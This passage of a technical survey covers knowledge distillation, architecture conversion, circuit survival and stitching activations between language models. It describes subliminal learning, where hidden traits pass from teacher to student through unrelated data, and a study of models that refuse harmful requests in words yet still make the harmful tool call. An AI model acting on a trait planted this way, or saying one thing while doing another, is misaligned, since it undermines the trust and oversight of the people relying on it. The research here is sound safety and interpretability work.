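Stanton and colleagues distinguish a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which they measure as the share of inputs on which its top answer matches the teacher's. Fidelity exceeded 99% for a small network that classified handwritten digits. They then distilled ResNet-56, a larger image classifier, into a student with the same architecture. The student could in principle have copied the teacher exactly, but the two agreed on less than 80% of photographs from 100 classes.

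Some of this agreement has little to do with distillation, since two accurate networks will often agree anyway. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best students agreed with it on 86% of images. Students of a completely different teacher often agreed with the group of five nearly as much.

The main obstacle to matching the teacher was optimisation. In a simpler test with ResNet-20, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student's weights part of the way from random values to the teacher's final ones. Training still ended in a poor match when the student started 25% of the way, but agreement came close to 100% when it started at 37.5%. Starting from the teacher's own initial weights made no difference to agreement. These results favour conversions that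 copy most of the source's trained weights, although both networks in the experiment had the same architecture.

Distillation makes the student behave more like the teacher. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared decision boundaries, the borders between inputs that get different answers. A distilled student's boundaries were almost always closer to the teacher's than those of an independently trained network. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students with higher fidelity also gained more accuracy from distillation, but that fidelity never reached 100%.

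### Four differences, and a gradual border

The table compares distillation in its basic form with a conversion that replaces one part at a time.

| | Distillation | Part-by-part conversion |
|---|---|---|
| What the target inherits | The teacher's outputs, as training targets | The source's activations, as training targets, and often the weights of every part that stays the same |
| What training constrains | The final output on the training inputs | The output of each new part, and usually the final output later on |
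| What a developer can check piece by piece | Nothing, because no part of the student has an assigned counterpart | Each new part, by comparing it with the old one or running it inside the source |
| What stays free | Every internal step | How each part computes its output, and whatever the comparison ignores |

The last row depends on how a method compares activations. If it uses the squared difference, the new part has to produce nearly the same numbers as the old one, so the next layer of the source can read them. A method that uses CKA, the similarity measure described earlier, is less strict. To calculate the linear version, one takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives one table of numbers per network. If K and L are the two tables after centring,

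CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Rotating all the activations leaves the dot products unchanged, so a new part can score a perfect 1 and still produce numbers that the next layer, or an old probe, can't use.

Most methods fall between the two columns. *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression* (2020) counts methods that match internal representations, or the relations between them, as forms of distillation. DistilGPT-2, a distilled model, began with a copy of every other layer of GPT-2. Conversely, conversions of transformers into recurrent models usually end with a stage of distillation. The label is therefore a poor guide to what a target has kept. It's more useful to know which weights the developer copied, which activations the training matched, and how much unconstrained training followed.

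### Network of Theseus

Network of Theseus, published in December 2025, takes its name from the ancient puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. Subramaniam and colleagues call the source model the guide. The conversion works as follows:

1. Replace one layer of the guide with a new module, and train the module to maximise CKA between its activations and those of the original layer. All other layers stay frozen.
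2. Replace the next layer, and train both new modules together to match their counterparts in the guide.
3. Continue in this way, each time training all the modules added so far, until none of the old layers remain.
4. Train the complete target on the task itself, without the guide.

At each stage, the loss is the average of 1 − CKA over the modules replaced so far. Old and new modules don't have to correspond one to one. In the conversion from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, for example, each new block learns to match four old ones.

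Subramaniam and colleagues converted ResNet-18, an image classifier, into fully connected layers. In GPT-2, they replaced each attention layer with two simple recurrent layers. In DINOv2, an image transformer, they replaced attention with an MLP that processes each image patch separately, so those layers no longer pass information between patches.

The table gives the results with CKA. The baseline has the target's architecture and was trained on the task for as many steps as the whole conversion took, but without alignment to a guide. Image models are scored by accuracy on ImageNet (higher is better), and language models by perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better).

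| Conversion | Guide | Target, trained guide | Target, untrained guide | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to fully connected | 69.7% | 62.1% | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| DINOv2 to separate patches | 81.0% | 72.6% | 70.4% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 73.8% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| GPT-2 to recurrent | 37.5 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 119.4 |
| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | 22.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 28.0 |

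The order of training matters a great deal. Freezing each module before adding the next gave the fully connected network only 30.7%, less than the baseline, because errors in early layers carried forward. Training each module separately gave 45.1%, and replacing all the layers at once gave 58.0%.

The results with untrained guides suggest that much of the gain comes from the guide's architecture, although Subramaniam and colleagues describe the method as preserving the guide's performance. An untrained guide has random weights and no abilities to preserve, yet it produced 94% of the improvement over the baseline in the fully connected network and 89% in the recurrent one. For GPT-2 Large, the difference between the trained and untrained guides was far smaller than the variation between runs. These targets must have gained mainly from the guide's architecture, which gave them a better starting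 point for the final training. The trained guide contributed more in the ResNet-50 and DINOv2 conversions, where the untrained one produced only about half of the improvement.

Subramaniam and colleagues also say learning from untrained guides sets their method apart from distillation, which works poorly with untrained teachers. However, *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) reports that students can learn useful image features by imitating the outputs of a randomly initialised teacher with the same architecture.

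Where the gain came from matters to anyone who hopes to study the target in place of the guide, though it makes little difference to someone who wants a network that runs on particular hardware. A perplexity of 50.6 instead of 37.5 already means that the recurrent network predicts text differently from GPT-2. The final training on the task also has no term that keeps the activations aligned, so a high CKA at the end of the replacement stages may not last.

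### From transformers to recurrent models

The most developed conversions between architectures replace attention in language models. An attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size. In linear attention, one of the simplest types, the state S and the output o at token t are

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

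o_t = S_t q_t

where q, k and v are the query, key and value, as in ordinary attention. Suppose the keys have two entries and the values are single numbers. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1) gives the state (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Storing 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes the state to (11, 15), and the same query now returns 11. Ordinary attention keeps the three entries separate, so it can still find the 5. This is why exact recall from long texts is the ability that suffers most. Newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet let old content fade and partly erase what the state holds under a key before writing to it, but the state still has a limited capacity.

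Two methods from 2024 established the approach. MOHAWK, by Bick and others, converted transformers into state-space models, a family of recurrent networks with a linear update rule. It first matched how each layer mixes tokens, then each block's output, and finally the whole model's predictions. Mamba in the Llama, by Wang and others, produced a hybrid that kept some attention layers.

Early reports that a model could do without attention altogether relied mostly on tests with short texts. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) points out that such tests don't measure long-range recall, and that linear attention saves very little on short texts. Most recent work therefore produces hybrids.

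*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) presents HALO, a method that shows how a developer can check a conversion piece by piece. HALO copies the query, key, value and output weights of each attention layer into a recurrent layer, and trains that layer to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original's. It then puts each recurrent layer into the original model on its own and measures how much recall and common-sense reasoning decline. It keeps attention in the quarter of layers whose replacement reduces recall most relative to reasoning. Finally, it distils the whole model and then trains it on longer texts.

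These conversions need widely varying amounts of training data. Chen and colleagues count 20 billion training tokens for Mamba in the Llama and 400 billion for Jet-Nemotron, from August 2025. HALO needed 2.3 billion, less than 0.01% of the data used to train the Qwen3 models it converts.

Even the hybrids tended to break down when writing long answers, and some converted models ended up repeating themselves or writing unrelated prose. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, attribute this to distilling on text that the student did not write. When the student writes by itself, a mistake enters the recurrent state and affects every later prediction, and the student has not been trained to recover.

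The OPAL method adds a long stage of on-policy distillation. The student model generates text, the original model scores every token, and training reduces the divergence between the two models' predictions on that text. The passages start at 512 tokens and double in length each time progress stalls, up to about 32,000. OPAL used 3 billion tokens in total, 2 billion of them in this stage.

Raje and colleagues converted Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL, replacing 27 of the 36 attention layers in each. For long texts, this cuts the memory needed for stored keys and values to about a quarter. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, the converted models scored 92% and 93.8%, compared with 96.4% and 97% for the originals. They averaged 67.6% and 72.2% across all the mathematics tests, while the best model from earlier conversion methods averaged 21.6%. They also matched the originals at finding a fact hidden in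 texts of up to 32,000 tokens, whereas the best earlier method kept 68% of its original model's performance.

These are the strongest results so far, but they don't show that everything carried over. The training data included artificial retrieval tasks, which partly explains the perfect retrieval result. On common-sense tests, where earlier conversions had looked best, the models kept between 87% and 94% of the originals' performance. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) also found that several converted models with good long-range recall lost much of it when they were trained further to reason step by step.

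Stage one of OPAL trains only the new layers, but distillation then changes every weight in the model, including those in the MLPs copied from the source. A close match for one layer after stage one is therefore no evidence about the finished model.

### What happens to circuits

DistilGPT-2 is a good test of whether mechanisms survive distillation because researchers already know several circuits in its teacher, GPT-2 small. DistilGPT-2 has six layers, half as many as its teacher. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) examined two circuits and found that one disappeared and the other largely survived.

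The circuit for the Mary and John sentences disappeared in DistilGPT-2. GPT-2 chose the right name in 94.8% of cases and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. Of the circuit's 26 heads, 19 are in the upper half of GPT-2. No head in DistilGPT-2 had come to copy the right name in their place. Some had attention patterns that correlated strongly with those of GPT-2's copying heads, but they didn't favour the correct name. DistilGPT-2 may simply choose the name that occurs more often, though Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test this.

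The surviving circuit handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1504 to the year 15", which any number above 04 would sensibly continue. DistilGPT-2 gave such a number in 87.3% of cases, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2. A head in DistilGPT-2's fifth layer had almost the same attention pattern as the head that compares the years in GPT-2's tenth layer, with an average correlation of 0.945. Patching confirmed that the early heads reading the first year still mattered, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not trace the whole path through DistilGPT-2.

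They conclude that overall measures such as perplexity can't show that a circuit has been lost. But the student's perplexity here was about 50% higher than the teacher's, which would have made a careful developer suspicious.

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared how the same two models continue a sequence of numbers. The student, DistilGPT-2, had merged the work of two MLPs into one, dropped a head that detects repeated items, and come to depend more heavily on each remaining part. Ablating the head that finds the next number reduced the preference for the right answer by 35% in GPT-2 and by 78% in DistilGPT-2. They found the same increased dependence in students of BERT and Llama.

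To compare models automatically, Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score. It pairs each part of the teacher with the most similar part of the student and averages, over all pairs,

similarity × (1 − |difference in influence|)

where influence is how much ablating a part hurts the task, relative to the most important part of the same model. The score for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on the Mary and John task was 0.92 out of 1, although the published figures imply that the student preferred the wrong name on average. Parts that have no influence in either model count as agreeing, so a large number of irrelevant parts can raise the score. A high value is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism has survived.

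Other studies find that distillation makes students internally more like their teachers, but also simpler. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) examined interactions, the joint effects of groups of input words on the output. Distilled students shared more of the teacher's strongest interactions than undistilled students did, and their other interactions shrank almost to zero. In image classifiers, *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) found that students suppress rare features and rely on a smaller set.

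If a mechanism matters, one can make it part of the training objective. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, worked with a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. They paired heads in a small Llama model with heads in a larger one by comparing how much accuracy fell when they ablated each head, then added a loss of 1 − CKA for each pair. The results for the student with 1 billion parameters were:

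| Measure | Before training | Teacher's answers only | Answers and matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation between paired heads' causal importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The last row is better evidence than the first because it comes from patching experiments on new prompts, while the first row measures CKA, which was part of the loss. A correlation of 0.55 is far from a full match, though. A student with 3 billion parameters reached 82% accuracy with matched heads, 78% with ordinary distillation, and 63% with heads paired at random.

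These studies suggest that distillation doesn't reliably preserve mechanisms. Training on the teacher's answers made the paired heads in Llama only slightly more like the teacher's, but a mechanism can survive by chance, as the one for comparing years largely did. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more broadly that developers should treat distillation as lossy and report the losses that matter for the intended use.

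### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer properties that nobody chose. In 2025, Cloud and others described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the replies that contained only numbers. The student had never seen the instruction, but it named owls as its favourite animal more often than before training. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), such students also bring up owls in answers to everyday questions.

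Cloud and others attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its output on number questions is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 1, which also raises its output on number questions to 1. Training a student from the same zeros to output 1 on those questions raises both weights to 0.5, so its preference for owls also rises to 0.5, although it trained only on numbers. In a model where different weights control the two behaviours, the same training might have no such effect.

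A shared starting point makes the effect much stronger, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that it isn't necessary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many students on numbers from biased teachers and counted how many had a stronger preference for the animal than any student of an unbiased teacher. The last column gives the typical increase in those students' probability of naming the animal.

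| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The preference even passed between models with different architectures, though weakly. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, using the same model for teacher and student had no consistent advantage. Part of the signal lies in how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that occurred at the same frequencies, and these still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

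Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained a LoRA adapter, a compact update to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of replies when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the original 8.9%. Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights of a much smaller model. Both results may be correct, since the models and training settings differed.

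Filtering the training data is therefore not enough to control what a student learns from its teacher. A developer has to test the student directly for unwanted traits. The same applies to converted models, which often copy most of the source's weights and so start with many of its traits.

### When distillation is the better choice

Distillation has practical advantages over conversion. The two models don't need matching parts or even the same kind of design, and the teacher doesn't have to be a neural network. Training on text generated by the teacher requires no access to its weights or activations. Circuit distillation, by contrast, needs full access to the teacher, an already identified circuit, and a student that can already do the task to some extent. Wadhwa and colleagues recommend ordinary distillation to anyone who wants a generally capable small model.

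A student can also improve on its teacher by failing to copy it exactly. In some of Stanton and colleagues' experiments, students were more accurate than teachers with the same architecture, and increasing fidelity reduced the students' accuracy. Haskins and Adams found an MLP in GPT-2 that pushes the model towards repeating the last number in a sequence instead of giving the next one. DistilGPT-2 has no clear counterpart to it. The MLP lowered the preference for the right answer by only about 2%, but the example shows how a student can omit a harmful component of its teacher.

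This means distillation could be used to remove an ability deliberately, by training the student only on outputs that don't display it. A conversion that copies weights and matches activations is less suitable because it tends to preserve the unwanted ability too. But in subliminal learning, a student can pick up a trait from outputs that don't appear to display it, especially when it starts from the same model as the teacher. Starting the student from a different model should reduce that risk, but it also gives up the head start that shared weights provide.

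## Mapping activations between small and large models

A stitch maps the activations of one existing network to those of another, without producing a new network as distillation and part-by-part conversion do. Its main attraction is that researchers could save compute by looking for probes, steering vectors or SAE features in a small model and transferring what they find to a large one.

### Fitting a stitch

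Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted stitches between small and large models of the same family. The procedure is:

1. Run both models on the same text and save their residual streams. Chen and colleagues used 180,000 passages from web pages. The two models split text into the same tokens, so each token gives a pair of vectors, x from the small model and z from the large one.
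2. Choose which layers to pair. Chen and colleagues picked a layer in the small model and compared it with every layer of the large one using SVCCA, which finds the main directions of variation in each set of activations and measures how strongly combinations of them correlate. Layer 6 of GPT-2 small, for example, matched layer 10 of GPT-2 medium best.
3. Fit two affine maps together, up(x) = Ux + u and down(z) = Dz + d.

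The loss for each token is

L = MSE(up(x), z) + MSE(down(z), x) + α MSE(down(up(x)), x) + α MSE(up(down(z)), z)

where MSE is the average squared difference between matching entries. The first two terms make each map predict the other model's activations. The last two penalise a vector that doesn't return to its starting point after a trip to the other model and back. Chen and colleagues tried several values of α and settled on 1. They could have trained the maps on next-token prediction instead, but that would have meant computing gradients through the later layers of both models.

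Suppose the small model's activation is a single number, x. The large model also represents an unrelated quantity n, which averages zero, and its activation is z = (x + n, n). If the loss has only its first two terms, the best up map turns x into (x, 0), because x gives no information about n. The best down map is z₁ − z₂, which recovers x exactly. If x is 3 and n is 2, the large model's activation is (5, 2). Mapping it down gives 3, and mapping that back up gives (3, 0), so n is lost.

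The table gives losses on ordinary text, including those of hybrids in which a stitch connects one model's early layers to the other's later layers.

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
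| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

The GPT-2 hybrid predicts text about as well as GPT-2 small, so the translation did little harm, but the later layers of the medium model did not improve the predictions either. The Gemma hybrid is worse than both of the models it combines. Its loss is 0.92 higher than that of the 9B model, which means it typically gives the correct token about 40% as much probability as the 9B model does.

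Chen and colleagues take these results as support for weak universality, the idea that models trained on the same data share many features. The evidence is stronger for the GPT-2 pair than for the Gemma pair. The last column is weaker evidence, because a map could preserve most of the large model's activations on a round trip without matching anything the small model represents. A hybrid can also score well for the wrong reason, which a later section covers.

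### Carrying over a sparse autoencoder

For the small model, the SAE's features f and the rebuilt activation x̂ are:

f = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Gf + g

To use it on the large model, one can map z down, apply the SAE, and map the result back up:

f = σ(E(Dz + d) + e) = σ(EDz + Ed + e)

ẑ = U(Gf + g) + u = UGf + Ug + u

This has the same form as the original SAE. The new encoder is ED with bias Ed + e, and the new decoder is UG with bias Ug + u. Chen and colleagues can therefore write down an SAE for the large model without training one.

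The new SAE's construction prevents it from detecting some changes in the larger model's activations. In the Gemma pair, D maps 3,584 dimensions to 2,304, so the 9B model's activations can change in at least 1,280 independent directions without changing any feature. The decoder has a similar limit, since its output passes through U and varies in at most 2,304 dimensions. In the small example, a feature ReLU(x − 1) becomes ReLU(z₁ − z₂ − 1), which equals 2 at both (5, 2) and (4, 1), although n differs. Any other transferred feature would also have the same value at both.

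Without further training, the transferred Gemma SAE left 0.42 of the variance in the 9B model's activations unexplained, compared with 0.21 for the original SAE on the 2B model. An SAE trained directly on the 9B model would be a fairer comparison, but Chen and colleagues don't give a figure for one.

They suggest that the limited number of dimensions partly explains the gap, but judging by their loss figures, something else matters more for GPT-2. Mapping the medium model's activations down and back up, with no SAE in between, raised its loss by only 0.04. The SAE raised GPT-2 small's loss by 0.08 when applied to the activations it was trained on. The transferred SAE, which combines the two steps, raised the medium model's loss by 0.96, possibly because the translated activations differ from real ones in ways the SAE handles badly. In the Gemma pair, the separate increases of 0.30 and 0.50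 roughly add up to the combined increase of 0.85.

A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. For the larger Pythia model, starting from the transferred weights cut the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variance by 30% to 50%, even counting the computation used to fit the stitch. Fitting the stitch took only about 1% as much computation as training an SAE in full.

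The saving depends on already having an SAE for the small model. Training that SAE took about 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and a full run on the larger model took about 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Halving the larger run saves about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is less than the small model's SAE took to train, so training one only for this purpose would increase the total compute. The transfer is still useful to a team that wants SAEs for both models anyway.

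### Which features transfer

To find out what kinds of features transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. A sentence listing fruit someone bought might become one listing pets someone fostered. They classed a feature as structural if it was active in every version and as semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list, for example, would be structural. They then correlated each feature's contribution to next-token predictions in GPT-2 small with that of its transferred copy in GPT-2 medium.

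Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings and handle sentence structure much as a smaller model does. The classification of features as structural or semantic is noisy because it depends on the rewriting model keeping the structure intact.

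The transfer was more surprising for a few features with known functions inside the network. One feature in GPT-2 small suppresses a particular attention head. Its copy in GPT-2 medium also suppressed a head, but it strengthened another, which Chen and colleagues couldn't explain.

### Probes and steering vectors

Steering vectors and probes need different translations. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset u cancels:

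(Ux₁ + u) − (Ux₂ + u) = U(x₁ − x₂)

A vector v therefore becomes Uv. To apply a probe w to the large model, one first maps the activation down:

w · (Dz + d) = (Dᵀw) · z + w · d

The probe's new direction is Dᵀw. In the example with z = (x + n, n), the steering direction for x is (1, 0) and the probe direction is (1, −1). Steering along the probe direction by mistake would turn (5, 2) into (6, 1), which raises x from 3 to 5 but also lowers n from 2 to 1.

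Even within one model, the direction that best detects a property can be a poor one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three chat models, adjusting the steering strength so that each disturbed predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The direction that best detected truthful answers changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between average activations did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in averages.

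Chen and colleagues tested probe transfer from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one on eight classification datasets. Transferred probes performed well above chance on most of them without retraining. Probes for programming languages and human languages transferred badly, but recovered when the researchers retrained them on the same transferred features.

The steering experiment used vectors computed to make Gemma 2 answer in another language. It measured how often the 9B model replied to 163 English prompts in that language, which almost never happened without steering. The table shows some of the 20 languages.

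| Language | Vector found in the 9B model | Vector transferred from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Dutch | 9% | 53% |

Vectors for common languages generally transferred better than those for rare ones. The small model's French and Dutch vectors outperformed the 9B model's own, probably because of a problem with the direct baseline. The 9B model's own vectors for these languages performed strangely badly, while the 2B model's own French vector worked on 83% of replies. Chen and colleagues summarise transfer as the ratio of the two columns, capped at 1. French therefore counts as a perfect transfer, although the ratio is informative only where the direct vector works.

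Transfer was also weaker for instructions about the format of a reply. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, near special tokens that mark the speakers' turns. The stitch wasn't trained on those tokens, because they don't occur in ordinary web text.

### The Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose a reason why stitches work. They hypothesize that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map approximately relates the activations at some layer of one to those at some layer of the other, for all inputs like those in the training data.

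They imagine that each model keeps part of a larger, shared space of features. If r is a vector in that space, the small model's activation is x = Sr and the large model's is z = Tr, ignoring constant offsets. Then z is approximately TS⁺x, where S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S, the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none. The map is only approximate because S discards part of r, which S⁺ can't recover. In the earlier example, r would contain both x and n, and the small model keeps only x. The map also relies on the assumption that both models activate the same features with the same strength.

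Bello and colleagues looked for this shared structure in two existing SAEs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Gemma 2 9B, each with 16,384 features. They fitted the best linear map from the 9B model's table of feature directions to the 2B model's. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, much smaller than the error for random tables of the same shape.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. If every feature direction has length 1, as is usual for SAEs, the whole 2B table has a norm of √16,384 = 128, so an error of 114 means the map accounted for only about 21% of the squared total. With 3,584 columns to fit 16,384 rows, a map fitted to unrelated numbers would account for about 22% by chance. The test also matches the two tables row by row, although separately trained SAEs don't list their features in a common order.

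The steering experiments are more convincing. Bello and colleagues fitted maps on ten million tokens and used them to move steering vectors from the 2B model to the 9B model. A transferred vector for talking about dogs made the 9B model write about dogs. A transferred vector that controls refusal had a similar effect to the 9B model's own vector over a range of strengths. However, each average covers only 15 replies, so a measured rate of 50% could be wrong by 25 percentage points.

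Another test used multiple-choice questions about a model's own inclinations to compare the 9B model's preferences under direct and transferred steering. The two sets of preferences were highly correlated on most tasks. But both come from the same model answering the same questions, so they would correlate even if the steering vectors had no effect. At a steering strength of zero, the correlation is exactly 1. A better test would correlate the changes that each kind of steering makes to the unsteered model's preferences.

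Oozeer and others (ICML 2025) independently studied the same kind of transfer. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's group reported mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used an autoencoder, a nonlinear network, as the map. They also trained the map on the same data from which they derived the steering vectors, whereas Bello and colleagues used general text. These differences in data and training could explain why the two groups disagree about affine maps.

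Bello and colleagues left open how large a difference in size a linear map can bridge. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, later transferred a steering direction from Qwen3-1.7B to models of the same family with up to 235 billion parameters. The direction makes a reasoning model continue its solution when it would otherwise stop to double-check. With the strength tuned separately for each model, it shortened answers to 400 mathematics questions by 30% to 35% at all four sizes tested. On harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size, so the direction also suppressed checks that the models needed.

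### Models from different families

The hypothesis covers models with the same tokenizer and training data. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, tested whether linear maps also work between independently trained models. They mapped one model's final activations into another model's space and used the second model's output layer to choose each token. When the two models split a text differently, Gorbett and Jana paired tokens that end at the same character or just after it. A language model rated the resulting text from 1 to 10, and text from the larger original models scored about 6.5 to 7.

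| Model that reads the text | Model whose output layer chooses tokens | Tokens that match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 93% | 4.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Qwen2.5-14B | 67% | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-Nemo | 67% | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 100% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | 23% | 1.7 |

Among models with at least 4 billion parameters, the share of matching tokens correlated strongly with the score (0.90). Token matching doesn't fully explain the score, since mapping between Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-14B worked in one direction but failed in the other. Very small source models failed even with an identical tokenizer.

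Results also depended on which model's output layer was used. On 100 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% alone and 68% when its activations were passed through Llama-3-8B's output layer, while Llama scored 58% alone and 48% through Qwen's. This makes sense, because an output layer can't add knowledge that the activations lack.

Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers and is not evidence of shared reasoning. Their evidence is that accuracy dropped to zero when they mapped activations between middle layers. But they passed the mapped activations straight to the target's output layer, skipping the layers in between. Llama's own middle activations aren't meant for its output layer either, so even a perfect map could fail this test. Chen and colleagues ran the target's remaining layers, which is why their middle-layer stitches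 could work.

Sadeghi and Becker provide a better test of the middle layers. They fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, a little less than halfway through each network, and used them to transfer probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models, in both directions. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUC of 0.97, keeping 85% means an AUC of 0.90. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases.

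Independently trained models therefore share a good deal of linear structure well before their last layers. The contrast between probes and steering vectors is less certain. An AUC can't exceed 1, so strong probes get similar scores, and on a scale without this ceiling the probes kept 65% to 79%. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. The next section addresses the separate question of whether similar activations imply a shared algorithm.

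### Reducing unsafe tool calls in larger models

A language model that can use tools, such as a program for editing records, sometimes refuses a harmful request in words but makes the harmful tool call anyway. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, October 2026) looked for a direction in small models associated with such calls and tested whether a translated version could reduce these calls in larger models.

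The researchers fitted each map on 1,024 harmless requests and no harmful ones. They reduced each model's activations to their 256 main directions of variation, then predicted one set from the other with ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients. They chose the steering strength using separate test scenarios in the larger model, and rejected any strength that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool use by more than five percentage points.

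| Larger model | Unsafe calls before | Unsafe calls after | Change with transferred direction | Change with direction found in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 18.6% | 10.9% | −7.65 points | −2.76 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.4% | 13.0% | −35.15 points | −29.92 points |

Accuracy on legitimate tool use fell by less than one point in Ministral and didn't change in Llama. In a third pair, from the Qwen family, the larger model made no relevant calls in the scenarios used to choose a strength, so there were none to reduce.

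The transferred direction has the better result in both rows, but in Ministral the selection procedure had given the model's own direction only a quarter of the transferred direction's strength. At equal strength, the model's own direction reduced unsafe calls by 10.54 points, more than the transferred one. Bonás and colleagues conclude that a transferred direction is not consistently better than one found in the larger model itself.

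Part of the effect may be a general reluctance to use tools when a request is harmful. Bonás and colleagues also fitted a direction to whether the model made any tool call for the same kinds of harmful request. This direction reduced unsafe calls by 28.41 points in Llama and 10.29 points in Ministral. Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.63 points.

The size of the reduction also depends on which model judges the calls. Three language models labelled the Llama responses, and no human checked the labels. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5, disagreed on 59% of the 952 responses that contained a candidate call. The reduction was 38.6 percentage points by Claude's labels and 12.4 by Grok's. The proportional reductions were much closer, at 72% by Claude's labels (from 429 unsafe responses to 120) and 68% by Grok's (from 146 to 47). The direction therefore fairly clearly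 removes most of the calls that either model labels unsafe, but how many unsafe calls there were is unclear.

### Moving weights instead of activations

Some methods try to move knowledge between models of different sizes by transferring weights, which is harder than moving a vector. The derivation for SAEs would also work for an entire MLP, but it would produce an extra component to attach to the other model. Changing the other model's existing matrices requires deciding which neurons in one model correspond to which in the other, and the two models have different numbers of neurons.

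LaTen, which Tan and others introduced in 2025, selects weights in a larger model, aligns them with a smaller model in a few training steps, and adds them to the smaller model. They found that neither LaTen nor earlier methods, which use the extracted weights as a starting point for fine-tuning, gave consistently stable results. They call the obstacle neural incompatibility: models of different sizes differ too much in structure and behaviour for their weights to be interchangeable.

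For this reason, Gu and others later used activations as the medium of transfer in SemAlign, and they report better results than with direct reuse of weights. ConTrans, which Dong and others published in 2024, transfers concept vectors instead of weights. It takes vectors for concepts such as honesty from a small model that has had safety training, and uses an affine map to add them to the residual stream of a larger model that hasn't.

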